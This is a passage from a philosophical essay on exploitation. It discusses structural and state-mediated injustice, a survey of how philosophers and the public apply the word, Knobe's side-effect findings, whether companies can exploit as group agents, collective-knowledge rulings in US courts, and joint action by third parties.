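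This is a good reason not to treat the background as fixed. Wenner and Gray call theories that do so "static", because they cover how people should behave in an unjust world but not how that behaviour helps to keep it unjust. They think such theories tend to protect the status quo, whatever the theorists intend. Zwolinski says that poverty and inequality need addressing too, and that he is only asking what to do about sweatshops in the meantime. The woman needs to decide this week whether to take the job, but we can also ask what the company is doing now that affects her choices next year.

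The argument doesn't show that a structure can exploit anyone. A company that weakens a law and then profits from the low wages is an identifiable exploiter, and often a deliberate one. Ferguson could agree that it exploits its workers if it meets his mental-state condition. Wenner and Gray don't offer a theory of exploitation, and they say their point applies equally to theorists who disagree about when exploitation is wrong.

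Derrick Gray had gone further on his own in *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation* (2020), which argues that theories of exploitation as a wrong within individual transactions have commitments inconsistent with taking it seriously as a wrong, at least in employment. He recommends and sketches a structural theory. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) likewise works towards an account of "systemic exploitation". It criticises applied philosophers for defining exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice becomes irrelevant to explaining what is wrong with it. This description fits Zwolinski's view of most sweatshops, but not Steiner's theory, which is also about transactions.

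### Laws that make workers easier to exploit

Governments can make people easier to exploit even when private employers get the profit. Mantouvalou (2024), in *Structures of Injustice, the Law, and Exploitative Work*, calls the result a state-mediated structure of injustice. She starts from Young's story of Sandy, a single mother who can't find a flat. Young thought no particular law was mainly to blame for Sandy's situation. Mantouvalou points out that we can't examine the laws that affected Sandy because Sandy is fictional, so Mantouvalou looks at a real case instead.

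Marcell, 26, left college to support his partner and son. He moved from London to Newcastle, where life was cheaper, and an employment agency found him 15 hours of cleaning a week. In 2015 he earned £6.70 an hour, the legal minimum. He wanted to become a security officer but couldn't afford the £220 licence. Later he got 22 hours a week, but he said he had been better off with 15 because he used to get help with his rent. None of the people he dealt with seems to have broken the law.

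Mantouvalou thinks that two sets of rules help to trap people like Marcell. The first concerns agency workers. British courts have often refused to treat the business where an agency worker does her job as her employer. In one case, a woman who had worked for the same organisation through an agency for three years lost her place as soon as she was off sick. The court acknowledged that agency workers have little protection, but decided that she couldn't claim employment rights against the organisation. The second concerns welfare. Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, people who refuse a job can lose their benefits, so some have to accept insecure work. Mantouvalou says this may have happened to Marcell.

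The government can say that these rules have respectable aims, such as flexible work and lower unemployment. Mantouvalou thinks it can be responsible without intending any harm. It is enough that identifiable rules make people vulnerable, employers systematically exploit them as a result, and the authorities know or ought to know this. She takes the test of knowledge from European human rights law. In a trafficking case, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Cyprus's visas for "artistes" because they made people vulnerable to traffickers.

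This test resembles Ferguson's clause on culpable ignorance, but Ferguson uses his clause to identify exploiters, while Mantouvalou uses her test to hold a state responsible for exploitation by others. She therefore accepts the encyclopedia's distinction. But in her examples, the vulnerability comes from an agent that could change the rules, so it is misleading to call that source mere background.

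One of Mantouvalou's colleagues objected that a few bad employers will abuse any law. Mantouvalou answers that she is concerned with widespread patterns, not with a few employers who find a loophole. Some employers will treat agency workers well, but this doesn't excuse a government whose rules regularly leave such workers at the mercy of employers who don't.

Marcell's story is better evidence of vulnerability than of exploitation. His employer gained nothing when he lost help with his rent. To show that someone was exploiting him, we would need to know that the agency or the supermarket he cleaned was getting his work on unfairly good terms. It would help to know whether the supermarket pays more to cleaners it hires directly.

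### Norms that nobody lobbied for

Some unfair arrangements last for decades without lobbyists or special laws. Herman (2026), in *Exploitation in higher education*, asks why exploitation persists in universities even though people have documented, protested and condemned it. Some scholars blame bias and market-minded policies. Herman thinks we also need to look at how people with unequal power bargain. People follow the norms of the academic hierarchy because they fear sanctions for breaking them, and these sanctions are worse for those with less power.

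Suppose a professor expects a doctoral student to spend ten hours a week on the professor's project, unpaid. A professor who breaks with this custom loses some free help and may annoy a few colleagues, but a student who refuses may lose the reference her career depends on. If her visa depends on her place at the university, she also risks having to leave the country. Herman argues that universities are connected to other social systems in ways like this, so people who are already disadvantaged elsewhere lose the most by resisting.

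Sceptics can say that the professor exploits the student and that the norm is only the background. Herman's account can explain why replacing the professor would probably make little difference, which the sceptics leave unexplained. But explaining why a practice lasts doesn't show what is wrong with it. Harmless customs, such as wearing gowns at graduation, may also last because people fear the consequences of ignoring them. We still need a reason to think the ten hours are unfair, and the professor's gain from unpaid work is an obvious one.

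### Who owes what

Whether we call structural cases exploitation or background injustice affects what we think people owe one another. The disagreement may also be partly about the word "exploitation", and Ferguson and colleagues have surveyed more than 2,000 people about how they use it.

If the garment worker suffers only from background injustice, her employer has no more duty to address it than other companies that benefit from the same injustice. It may close the factory without wronging her. If it exploits her by paying an unfair wage, it owes a better wage, and perhaps back pay, to her in particular. If it helped to weaken the labour law, it may also owe something to people it has never employed, since workers at rival factories earn less as a result.

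In the last case, closing the factory wouldn't solve the problem, because the woman would go back to sorting scrap for $3 a day and the law would still be weak. The nonworseness claim assumes that the company is free to walk away, but it may not be if it has helped take away her better options. The company would also have trouble objecting that better wages might drive employers out of the country if its own threats to leave had weakened the law.

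*Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019) argues that some people count as exploiters even though they don't deal directly with the person they exploit. It treats exploitation as something several parties can do together, which it uses to explain why third parties can have duties to make up for it. On this view, a clothing brand that agrees on a very low price with a factory might be one of the exploiters, even though only the factory owner signs the workers' contracts.

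The description also affects what governments should do. Allen Wood distinguishes interfering with exploitative deals from redistributing resources so that people no longer need to accept such deals. A minimum wage is an example of the first, and a welfare payment of the second. Diversion effects are a reason to prefer redistribution, which doesn't take away the woman's job. But if companies are using their profits to keep the law weak, leaving their deals alone will help them keep doing so.

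### Facts that would decide a case

Suppose the garment factory is the only large employer for miles around, and similar workers earn $8 in a town where several factories compete. Wertheimer would then have a reason to call the factory's wage exploitative, since he judged fairness by what people would pay in a competitive market. If a dozen local factories were competing for well-informed workers and all paid $5, he would have a reason to think the wage wasn't exploitative.

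She might instead discover that a colonial government stole the villagers' land a century ago. For Steiner, this could be enough to show that the villagers are exploited, provided that their wages would be higher without the theft. Zwolinski would still ask whether the terms are unfair in themselves. Wenner and Gray's argument wouldn't yet apply to the company, because nothing suggests that it took part in the theft or is keeping the villagers poor now.

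Company emails about a campaign to stop a new labour law would be much more damaging. The blog's defence of sweatshops depends on the absence of such evidence, and Zwolinski's claim about what is typically true leaves room for exceptions. Millum's argument would also be harder to apply, because the company would have changed the law partly to hire the workers more cheaply, so its duty to them would no longer be independent of its dealings with them. For Mantouvalou, the important emails would be those in which officials learned that employers were systematically taking advantage of the weaker law.

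The journalist might find no campaign and no cruel manager, only that the factory has had four owners who each paid about the same, and that almost all the workers are women from a group that other employers won't hire. McKeown could call this structural exploitation, since the transfer of labour from these women continues when the owners change. A sceptic would ask whether $5 was a fair wage and, if it wasn't, would say that four owners had exploited the women one after another.

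## How philosophers and the public apply the word

Some of the disagreement about the garment factory is over what "exploit" means. Philosophers usually approach this by describing a case and giving their intuitions about it, but those intuitions can differ. Vrousalis thinks Ant exploits Grasshopper, while Arneson sees nothing wrong with much the same deal. A case can also have several features that might each make it wrong. Ferguson and the economist Roberto Veneziani object in a critique of Vrousalis that the pit example doesn't show whether the offer to the woman is wrong because it is coercive, because she doesn't accept it voluntarily, or because it is unfair.

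Ferguson and Veneziani ran an experiment with two other economists, Peter Hans Matthews and David Ronayne. They asked about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories, a method that lets researchers change one feature at a time.

### Thirty-one stories about mugs

The survey described in *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022) uses 31 stories about making, buying or selling mugs, which few people have strong feelings about. The stories differ mainly in whether someone explicitly uses power, whether there is inequality, and whether the scenario is "relational", which presumably means that the people in it deal with each other. Some also mention luck, basic needs, an unjust source of power, or disrespect. Ferguson registered the design eight days before the survey opened.

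Everyone first read the same two control stories and then eight randomly chosen ones. After each story, they answered the question "how exploitative is this scenario in your opinion?" by moving a slider between 0 ("not at all exploitative") and 100 ("maximally exploitative").

The researchers found philosophers through blogs, a mailing list and about 2,600 addresses on the websites of highly ranked departments. A year later, they recruited members of the public through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. There were two waves of these participants. Most of the first lived in Britain, and the second was American. Members of the public rated ten stories each, while philosophers could rate ten more. The researchers collected over 23,000 ratings, so quite a few philosophers must have rated the extra ten.

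Even so, the philosophers' first sets include only about 150 ratings for each non-control story, so the comparison with the public is more reliable for the general pattern than for any one story. The comparison was also exploratory, because the researchers had no hypothesis about how the groups would differ.

### Inequality and power together

Ferguson and colleagues found that when both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of participants called the scenario not at all exploitative. Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other, and also when one side had a monopoly. When a scenario included both, ratings rose by more than the sum of the two separate increases.

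Suppose, for illustration, that people rate a fair deal 5 on average, an unequal deal 25, and an equal deal with a monopolist 20. Inequality adds 20 points and power adds 15, so an unequal deal with a monopolist would get 40 if the two effects just added up. If it got 60, the other 20 points would come from the combination of inequality and power.

Ratings were higher still when the power came from an injustice. Disrespectful attitudes and bad luck made much less difference. Philosophers and the public mostly agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave more to unequal outcomes and disrespect.

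These results are less surprising given that each participant read several stories, which makes an effect easier to detect but may also exaggerate it. Someone who has just read about two fair mug sales will notice when the third story adds a monopoly, and may assume that the researchers want to know whether it matters. But this doesn't explain why disrespect had so little effect, since participants could notice that too.

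### What the ratings mean for each theory

Participants in the study thought that a monopoly mattered to exploitation even when the gains were equal, and that inequality mattered even when nobody had power over anyone. This is some evidence against theories that define exploitation only as an unfair division of the gains or only as domination.

The study provides less evidence on whether exploitation is everywhere. The low ratings for fair deals do little to support Ferguson's argument that purely distributive accounts make exploitation pervasive, because a defender of those accounts would also give a low rating to a deal in which both sides gain equally. The hard case was the bus fare, which is nearly always a little unfair to someone. A single slider doesn't show whether a person who gives such a deal a 3 accepts that it is trivial exploitation, as Steiner could claim, or is fairly sure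 that it isn't exploitation at all.

The result for inequality and power together seems to fit Vrousalis's view that exploitation is enrichment through domination. Ferguson and Veneziani had argued for a similar view, that the best version of the Marxist theory combines domination with an unequal exchange of labour. But inequality raised ratings even without power, and Vrousalis would have to call those deals unfair rather than exploitative, as he did with the farmers who refused to help guard the village.

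The results for injustice partly support Steiner, who thinks it matters whether an arsonist or a lightning bolt burned down the heirloom owner's house. But he also thinks exploitation requires an injustice. Participants seem to disagree, because inequality and monopoly raised their ratings by themselves. For them, a past injustice makes exploitation worse but isn't necessary for it. The effect of past injustice also fits poorly with Goodin's view that our duty to the vulnerable is the same whatever made them vulnerable.

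Young's theory and the Marxist theories are much harder to assess from stories about mugs. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports that participants on the left and right largely agree about what exploitation is, and calls the results a vindication of the left's "structural critique of economic relations". This goes too far, because a story about a mug seller with a monopoly is about one person's power over another, even if the power came from an injustice. People's responses to it don't show whether they would apply the word to a labour market in which no single employer has much power, or to a pattern of housework across millions of marriages.

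The left and right may also agree less than they seem to. A libertarian and a Marxist can both say that exploitation is the unjust use of power for gain, but disagree about whether an ordinary employer has such power.

Ferguson himself has relied on intuitions that the survey leaves out. In a 2025 paper with Lavender McKittrick-Sweitzer, he starts from the intuition that people who buy sweatshop clothes take part in exploiting workers they never deal with. It would be useful to know how many people share this intuition, especially among those who buy the clothes.

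The researchers are more cautious in their abstract, where they write that the design "does not test existing theories of exploitation" but examines the properties from which those theories are built. That description seems better.

### What the stronger party knew

None of the seven features is the stronger party's knowledge or intention. Disrespect comes closest, but a seller can despise a customer and still charge her a fair price, or respect her and overcharge her by mistake. The weak effect of disrespect is therefore only slight evidence against Ferguson's mental-state condition.

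People may have assumed guilty knowledge in the stories that didn't mention it, so their high ratings of those stories don't show that they think exploitation can happen without it. If a story says that a monopolist uses her power and takes most of the gains, most readers will suppose that she knows what she is doing. People seem quick to make this kind of assumption about prices. Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024), in *When Goliath sells to David*, note that when a crisis makes something scarce and its price jumps, people often attribute the increase to sellers' selfishness instead of the scarcity.

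This could even explain part of the combined effect of inequality and power. An unequal deal between equals might be a favour or a mistake, but it looks deliberate when the person who gains more also has a monopoly. Some of the extra points may therefore reflect the intentions readers attribute to the monopolist.

The wording of the question matters too, because participants rated how exploitative a scenario was, and a scenario can seem exploitative to someone who wouldn't call anybody in it an exploiter. Ferguson defines when one person exploits another, so a fair test would have to ask participants whether one person exploited another.

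*Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation* describes an experiment that varied the victim's knowledge rather than the exploiter's. Pairs of players took senior and junior roles over several rounds, and the seniors repeatedly tried to use their power to exploit the juniors. They succeeded only when the juniors didn't fully know how their own effort affected the seniors' earnings. How acceptable people found the exploitation depended on whether the junior could detect it. This is a good reason to expect the exploiter's knowledge to matter too, but it isn't evidence of how much.

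### Four versions of one purchase

A better experiment would keep the deal the same and change only the buyer's mind. Suppose Ana buys mugs from potters, usually for £8 each. A thief steals Ben's van, so he can't take his mugs to anyone else, and he sells them to Ana for £4. Each participant reads one of four explanations of the price:

- Ana hears about the theft and cuts her offer to £4 to profit from it.
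- Ana lowers each potter's price a little every month until he threatens to leave, and Ben never does. She assumes his clay is cheap. A letter in which he explains about the van has been lying unopened on her desk for weeks.
- Ana sets her prices in the same way and makes the same assumption, but Ben hasn't written and she has no reason to doubt it.
- Ana means to pay £8, but the printer makes a mistake in Ben's contract that she has no reason to suspect. Ben thinks £4 is her offer and signs.

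If exploitation requires intention, Ana exploits Ben only in the first version. Ferguson would add the second, because Ana ought to have opened the letter. If responsiveness is enough, she also exploits him in the third, since his price fell because he couldn't leave and she profited from lowering it. Steiner would also include the fourth, because without the theft Ben would have taken his mugs elsewhere.

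The researchers should ask separately whether the price is unfair, whether Ana exploits Ben, and how much blame she deserves. If ratings of exploitation and blame fall together from one version to the next, people are probably using the word as an accusation. If ratings of exploitation stay level while blame falls, Steiner's comparison with the stolen bicycle is closer to how people think. It would also help to ask participants afterwards what Ana knew, because some will have assumed she guessed.

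Nobody should see all four versions, because a person who reads them side by side will notice that only Ana's knowledge changes and may come up with a theory of exploitation in response.

### The chairman who didn't care

A fifth version could have Ana foresee that Ben will lose out but aim at something else, like the company that opened a shop for strategic reasons and expected to underpay its staff. Some evidence already exists about how people judge foreseen harm.

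In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the chairman is just as indifferent but the programme helps the environment, and only 23 per cent of them said he helped it intentionally.

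The result is unusually robust. Richard Klein and many other psychologists repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018). Participants rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale, averaging about 5.3 when it was harmful and 2.2 when it was helpful, a bigger difference than in the original study.

However, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in Judgments of Intentional Action and Moral Evaluation Across Eight Cultures*, found the pattern reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional. They suspect this has to do with the chairman's status. The mug survey drew its public participants mainly from Britain and the United States, so its results may also be less general than they seem.

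Knobe's finding makes the intention condition easier to defend. If most people would say that the company in Ferguson's counterexample underpaid its staff intentionally, then a theorist who requires intentional exploitation can include this case. But doing something intentionally isn't quite the same as intending it. The philosopher Hugh McCann found that people are much less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. Ferguson's objection therefore still works against anyone who uses "intention" to mean the exploiter's aim.

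Using these judgements to decide who is an exploiter is also somewhat circular. A mental-state condition is supposed to help us work out whether someone has done wrong, but if people call the chairman's act intentional partly because they already think it was bad, they have reached the moral verdict first. Asking whether the shop intentionally underpaid its staff may then just be another way of asking whether it treated them badly.

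The finding may not apply to exploitation, because the environment gains nothing from the chairman's programme and can't agree to it, while the shop's staff gain from their jobs and accept the wage. The chairman also knows what will happen, so the experiment gives us no reason to think people would call Ana's low price intentional in the third and fourth versions, where she doesn't know that Ben is stuck.

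### What usage can settle

Surveys can show when philosophers are wrong about what "we" would say. Ferguson's blame problem depends on the claim that we normally blame exploiters, which is partly a claim about how people use the word. If most people are willing to speak of innocent exploiters, he would need another argument for his condition, or would have to say he was recommending a new use of the word.

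It is harder to infer what is right from how people use a word. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband couldn't rape his wife, and many people would have said the same in a survey. The survey would have accurately recorded how they used the word "rape", but it wouldn't have justified what the husbands did. People changed how they used the word because they came to see that these wives had suffered the same wrong as other rape victims, which an earlier survey of usage could not have shown them.

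Ferguson and his colleagues found that people call a deal more exploitative when one side gains more. Yet in his argument about valid consent, Ferguson denies that unfair shares are the main wrong. These positions are consistent, because unequal gains may be how people recognise exploitation even if the wrong lies mostly in something else, such as how the stronger party got the other to agree. But if Ferguson is right, some of the deals that participants rated as highly exploitative wronged nobody.

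## Companies whose policies exploit though no member intends it

In Knobe's story, a chairman hears that a programme will do harm and tells his staff to start it anyway. Large companies often make policy less directly, through a committee vote or targets that different managers set, and the policy can treat customers badly although nobody involved wanted that. If an exploiter must have a guilty mind, it is then hard to know whose mind to examine. One answer is that the company has beliefs and aims of its own, and so can be the exploiter.

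The philosopher Peter French defended this view of companies in his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who may decide what and rules for which decisions count as the company's. A director who says over lunch that prices ought to go up is only giving her opinion. But if the board votes for higher prices at a proper meeting, for reasons that fit the company's established policy, French would say the company raises its prices intentionally.

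Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses a more general test that he developed with Philip Pettit. An agent needs three things:

- States that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
- States that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals.
- The capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A dog passes this test, and so, in a minimal way, does a thermostat. List thinks companies, courts and states pass it too, whereas a crowd of pedestrians doesn't. A market doesn't either. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, follows List and Pettit in treating talk of what "the market" demands as shorthand for a pattern in what many people want and do. (Wollner would add that a group can exploit without being an agent.)

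### A vote on late fees

Suppose a lender charges customers £12 when they pay late, which roughly covers the cost of chasing them. A manager proposes raising the fee to £30. Under a company rule, a fee goes up if the board finds that the customers who pay it can't easily borrow elsewhere, that the increase will bring in more than it loses through defaults, and that the law allows it. The three directors vote on each finding, and the company secretary applies the rule.

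| | Customers can't easily leave | Increase will pay | Law allows it | Raise the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oscar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

The fee goes up, although all three directors think the increase is unjustified and would have rejected it if they had voted on the fee itself. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges who must decide whether someone has broken a contract. More generally, a democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions can't always follow the majority on every one of them. On the lender's board, a majority accepts each finding but everyone rejects what follows from them, so the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question.

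The company intends to collect £30 from late payers, and one reason it recorded is that they have nowhere else to go. Nadia intended only to answer three questions honestly and accept the result. She didn't think the customers were stuck, so she can't have meant to take advantage of that. Oscar did think they were stuck, but he expected the increase to lose money. Priya came closest to the company's view, since she thought the customers were stuck and the increase would make money, but she believed it was illegal.

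But once the secretary reads out the result, the directors know that the fee will be £30 and could reopen the matter. If they let the fee stand, they knowingly allow it. So the example shows that a company can adopt an aim that none of its directors has, but not that the company can pursue that aim for long without anybody knowing.

If £30 is unfair, the company meets the responsiveness condition, because it charges £30 only because it found that late payers can't leave and that the increase will be profitable. Ferguson's condition is harder to apply. The company made no finding about whether the fee wrongs anyone, so it doesn't believe that the fee does, but it could still be at fault for not realising. List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls its choices. The company's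 board can vote on whether a fee is legal, so it could also have voted on whether this one was fair. But any director could have proposed that vote, so the directors may have been negligent too.

The same procedure could even give the company a guilty belief that no director has. Suppose the board later votes on whether the £30 fee is far above cost, whether late payers lack alternatives, and whether charging such people far above cost wrongs them. Each finding could again pass two to one while every director rejects a different one. The company's findings would then imply that it is wronging its customers. Ferguson requires the exploiter to be aware of this belief at the time, and List argues that companies aren't conscious of anything. But it seems reasonable to count a conclusion recorded in the minutes as awareness, because the company then has access to a reason to charge less and can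 act on it.

### Whether only people exploit

Many people will object that a company is a fiction and only people exploit. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that when we ascribe beliefs or attitudes to a group, we are always indirectly ascribing them to its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are.

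Quinton's translation may work for the working class, but not for the lender. "The company means to charge £30" can't summarise what the directors want, since they were all against it. A sceptic can instead translate it as "three people voted and a fourth applied a rule to their votes", which explains the fee completely without mentioning any aim of the company's.

List's main argument is that social scientists can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists describe firms as pursuing profit based on their beliefs about the market, and models of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players. List thinks that if our best explanations need group agents, we are justified in believing in them until we find a reason not to. The argument is weak for a board of three, where we can trace every vote, but stronger for a company with 40,000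 staff, whose next move we may be able to predict from its goals without knowing who will decide. Even then, the sceptic can say that talking about group agents is just convenient and that a patient enough observer could do without it.

Even if the sceptic is right about that, it doesn't follow that nobody exploited the late payers. Shareholders receive the extra £18. If an injustice had left the customers with nowhere else to borrow, Steiner could call the shareholders exploiters, because he doesn't require them to know anything. Group agency matters here because of the mental-state condition. Before the result is known, the directors oppose the fee and the shareholders haven't heard of it, so if the company has no mind either, Ferguson may have nobody to accuse.

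List calls a case like this a responsibility gap. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List admits that disliking such gaps doesn't prove that companies can bear the missing responsibility, since a harm may be nobody's fault. A company must first meet his conditions for being held responsible. He suggests that the law could refuse to license powerful organisations that don't meet them, so that such a company could not run ferries.

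List thinks we can blame a company without letting its members escape blame, because those who design, authorise or carry out its decisions can each be to blame for their own part. But he denies that their shares of the blame must add up to the whole. He compares them to a person's muscles, which contribute to everything she does, though we hold her responsible and not them. The comparison is imperfect because directors, unlike muscles, can refuse to cooperate. Their ability to refuse is a good reason to blame directors who let the £30 fee stand, but it doesn't show that the company had no aim of its own.

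An exploiter also has to benefit. A company that makes more money gets closer to one of its goals, and that is enough for a benefit in Ehring's subjective sense. The company can benefit in this way even if it has no welfare of its own apart from its members' and, as List thinks, no moral importance in itself.

### Policies that nobody votes on

A company can also come to treat its customers badly without any vote. Suppose the lender has a hardship plan that cancels late fees for customers who ask about it. One manager wants shorter queues, so he gives call staff a bonus if their calls average under five minutes. Explaining the plan adds six minutes to a call, so staff who mention it lose the bonus, and after a few months hardly anyone brings it up. Another manager, whose bonus depends on fee income, sees that income rising and leaves things as they are. The customers in most trouble now pay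 the most, because they needed the plan and weren't told about it.

On French's theory, the company did not intend to hide the plan, since no authorised person decided to hide it. Critics of French have objected that official structures often don't describe how companies really make decisions, and this seems to be an example. List and Pettit's test also takes into account what the company does. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to mention the plan on every call. If managers try several scripts and keep the one that leads the fewest customers to apply, the company is acting as though it wants them not to apply. If managers adopt a clear script and accept the lost income, the earlier silence was probably a side effect of the target for short calls.

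In other cases, no target pushes staff towards the harm, but the facts that would reveal it are spread across departments. Suppose a large local employer starts paying wages on the 3rd of the month, while the lender's payments are due on the 1st. Complaints staff hear about this from customers. The accounts department sees that fees from that town have tripled. The product team knows that customers can change their payment date, but not that anyone needs to. Nobody has all three facts, so nobody sees that the lender is charging people £30 because their employer changed their payday, and that it could easily stop.

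Each kind of harm has to be prevented differently. A final vote on the fee itself would have stopped the board's policy, but it would do nothing about the call centre, where the managers need to change the bonus. The payday lender needs someone to read the complaints alongside the accounts. Lewis-Martin makes the related point that if a genuine group agent has caused an injustice, changing its structure or incentives is likely to work better than morally educating the people in it.

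### What a bank knows

American courts have had to decide whether a company knows something when each of its employees knows only part of it. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch. Each time he gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in a lump sum. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but this bank didn't report his until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

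A jury convicted the bank of 31 wilful failures to report. It acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers accused of helping to cause the failures. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. The bank appealed, partly over the judge's instructions on wilfulness, but the First Circuit upheld the convictions. The court also accepted an organisation's flagrant indifference to its legal duties as a second way to establish wilfulness.

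The bank wasn't exploiting McDonough, but the case produced an official finding that an organisation wilfully did wrong, even though the jury convicted none of the individuals tried with it.

Other judges have been less willing to add up what employees know. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of claiming payment while knowing it was breaking its contract's conflict-of-interest rules. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), the appeal court reversed a $6.49 million verdict because the trial judge had given a collective-knowledge instruction. The court objected that this let the government prove a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", as Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes it. FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l.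 Corp., No. 09-5385* (2010) explains that the court wanted to keep accidental and merely negligent breaches of contract outside the False Claims Act, which is supposed to punish fraud.

Courts have also struggled with this problem in securities fraud. Morvillo Abramowitz (2014), another law firm, describes two established approaches. One considers only what the employees who did the act knew, while the other attributes to the company whatever any of its agents knew, even those who had no part in the act. In October 2014 the Sixth Circuit adopted a middle approach, which counts the knowledge of people who made, prepared or approved a false statement and of senior managers who tolerated it.

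American courts still have no single rule for deciding whether a company "knows" something when each of its staff knows only part of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Bank of New England's case, so the First Circuit's decision stands, but other courts needn't follow it. The D.C. Circuit's decision interprets only one statute. The answer therefore depends on which law the company is accused of breaking and where.

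The critics seem right that adding up facts isn't the same as knowing what they imply, even for one person. A traveller might read that her train leaves from platform 4, hear an hour later that platform 4 is closed, and still walk there. She had both facts but didn't know she was going to the wrong place, though she should have worked it out. Similarly, knowledge scattered across a company is usually better evidence of culpable ignorance than of knowledge, and flagrant indifference is a clear case of such ignorance. A lender that leaves complaints about payday unread for a year ought to have known what it was doing, but if the employer changed its payday last week, the lender hasn't yet had a fair chance to find out.

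### Investors and brokers

Some people gain from a company's unfair terms without setting them. Erik Malmqvist and András Szigeti examine such third parties in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, using a family as their example. An elderly man hires a poor migrant woman to do his housework for very low pay, and his adult son benefits in one of three ways:

- The son lives elsewhere and receives an unexpected gift from the money his father has saved. He doesn't know where it came from.
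- The son lives elsewhere and keeps asking for money. His father says that running the house costs too much, and the son tells him to cut his costs, adding "I don't care how." The father hires the woman and passes on the savings, and the son knows their source.
- The son lives at home. He suggested hiring the woman, interprets for her and his father, enjoys the meals she cooks, and wants the arrangement to continue. His father alone decides her pay.

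Malmqvist and Szigeti say the son who receives the gift benefits innocently. The son who demands money is to blame for encouraging the exploitation and profiting from it, but he isn't an exploiter. The son at home is an exploiter, because he and his father exploit the woman together. They base this on Michael Bratman's theory of shared agency. In that theory, people act together when each intends the joint activity, including the other's part in it, they adjust to each other as they go, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The son who demands money doesn't meet these conditions, since he would be just as happy if his father spent less on food.

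Malmqvist and Szigeti use intention only to decide who has joined in, not whether the arrangement is exploitative, so their account doesn't return to the view that exploitation requires intention. The son at home joins in if he intends his part in something that is in fact exploitative, even if he doesn't think of it as exploitation.

The distinction makes sense, but it is somewhat generous to people who say "I don't care how." Someone who badly wants a result and carefully avoids asking for any particular method may do more to bring about the exploitation than an interpreter does. Malmqvist and Szigeti accept that a looser theory of joint action, such as Christopher Kutz's, might count the demanding son as acting with his father. They also say that the demanding son might owe the woman a larger sacrifice than the son at home does, though what beneficiaries owe is a separate question.

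A pension saver whose fund owns shares in the lender is like the son who received the gift, at least until she learns about the £30 fee. An investor who insists on higher profits and doesn't care how the lender makes them is like the son who demanded money. A broker might be like the son at home if he looks for customers likely to pay late, helps them with the forms, and takes a share of the fees under a plan he made with the lender.

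Nadia, Oscar and Priya don't fit any of these descriptions. They followed the voting rule together but didn't share an intention to raise the fee, so joint action can't explain how they could have exploited anyone when they voted. If there was an exploiter with a guilty mind at that point, it was the company. Malmqvist and Szigeti allow that companies can be exploiters if they are agents in their own right. But they warn that requiring third parties to form a single group agent with the exploiter would excuse too many third parties. The broker and the lender may have separate owners and boards, but if they planned the scheme together, the broker can't excuse himself by saying only the lender sets the fee.

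## Who must repair exploitation that is nobody's fault

A pension saver who unknowingly gains from a lender's unfair fees has done nothing wrong, and in some structural cases it is hard to find anyone who has. A critic might say that there is then no practical point in calling the case exploitation. When we accuse an employer of exploiting his staff, we want him to stop and perhaps to pay them back. If we say that a market or a set of rules exploits them, it isn't clear whom we are asking to do what.

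But people can have duties without being at fault, just as the woman who takes a stranger's coat by mistake has a duty to return it. The harder question is who has such duties when the exploitation involves thousands of people. Ferguson and Ostmann (2018), in *Sweatshops and Consumer Choices*, give a useful example. Alice can buy a shirt made in a Bangladeshi sweatshop for $5 or an identical one made under fair conditions in the United States for $20. Suppose she buys the $5 shirt. The worker who sewed it makes 100 shirts a day and earns $3. If a fair wage were $30, she would be underpaid by $27 a day, or 27 cents a shirt. (They doubt that any firm would really pay that much, so the true shortfall is probably smaller.)

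### Responsibility without blame

Young thought that we usually treat responsibility as liability. To hold someone liable, we show that she caused a harm, and normally also that she acted voluntarily and knew enough about what she was doing. Strict liability drops the last two requirements, but it still connects a particular agent to a particular harm.

This doesn't work well for Sandy, the single mother who may become homeless. Her landlord didn't have to sell her building, but neither law nor custom required him to find her another home. The developer who bought it planned to convert it into flats for well-paid professionals who wanted to live in the city centre. The professionals may know that people like them push out poorer tenants, but none of them can say that their own purchase pushed out Sandy.

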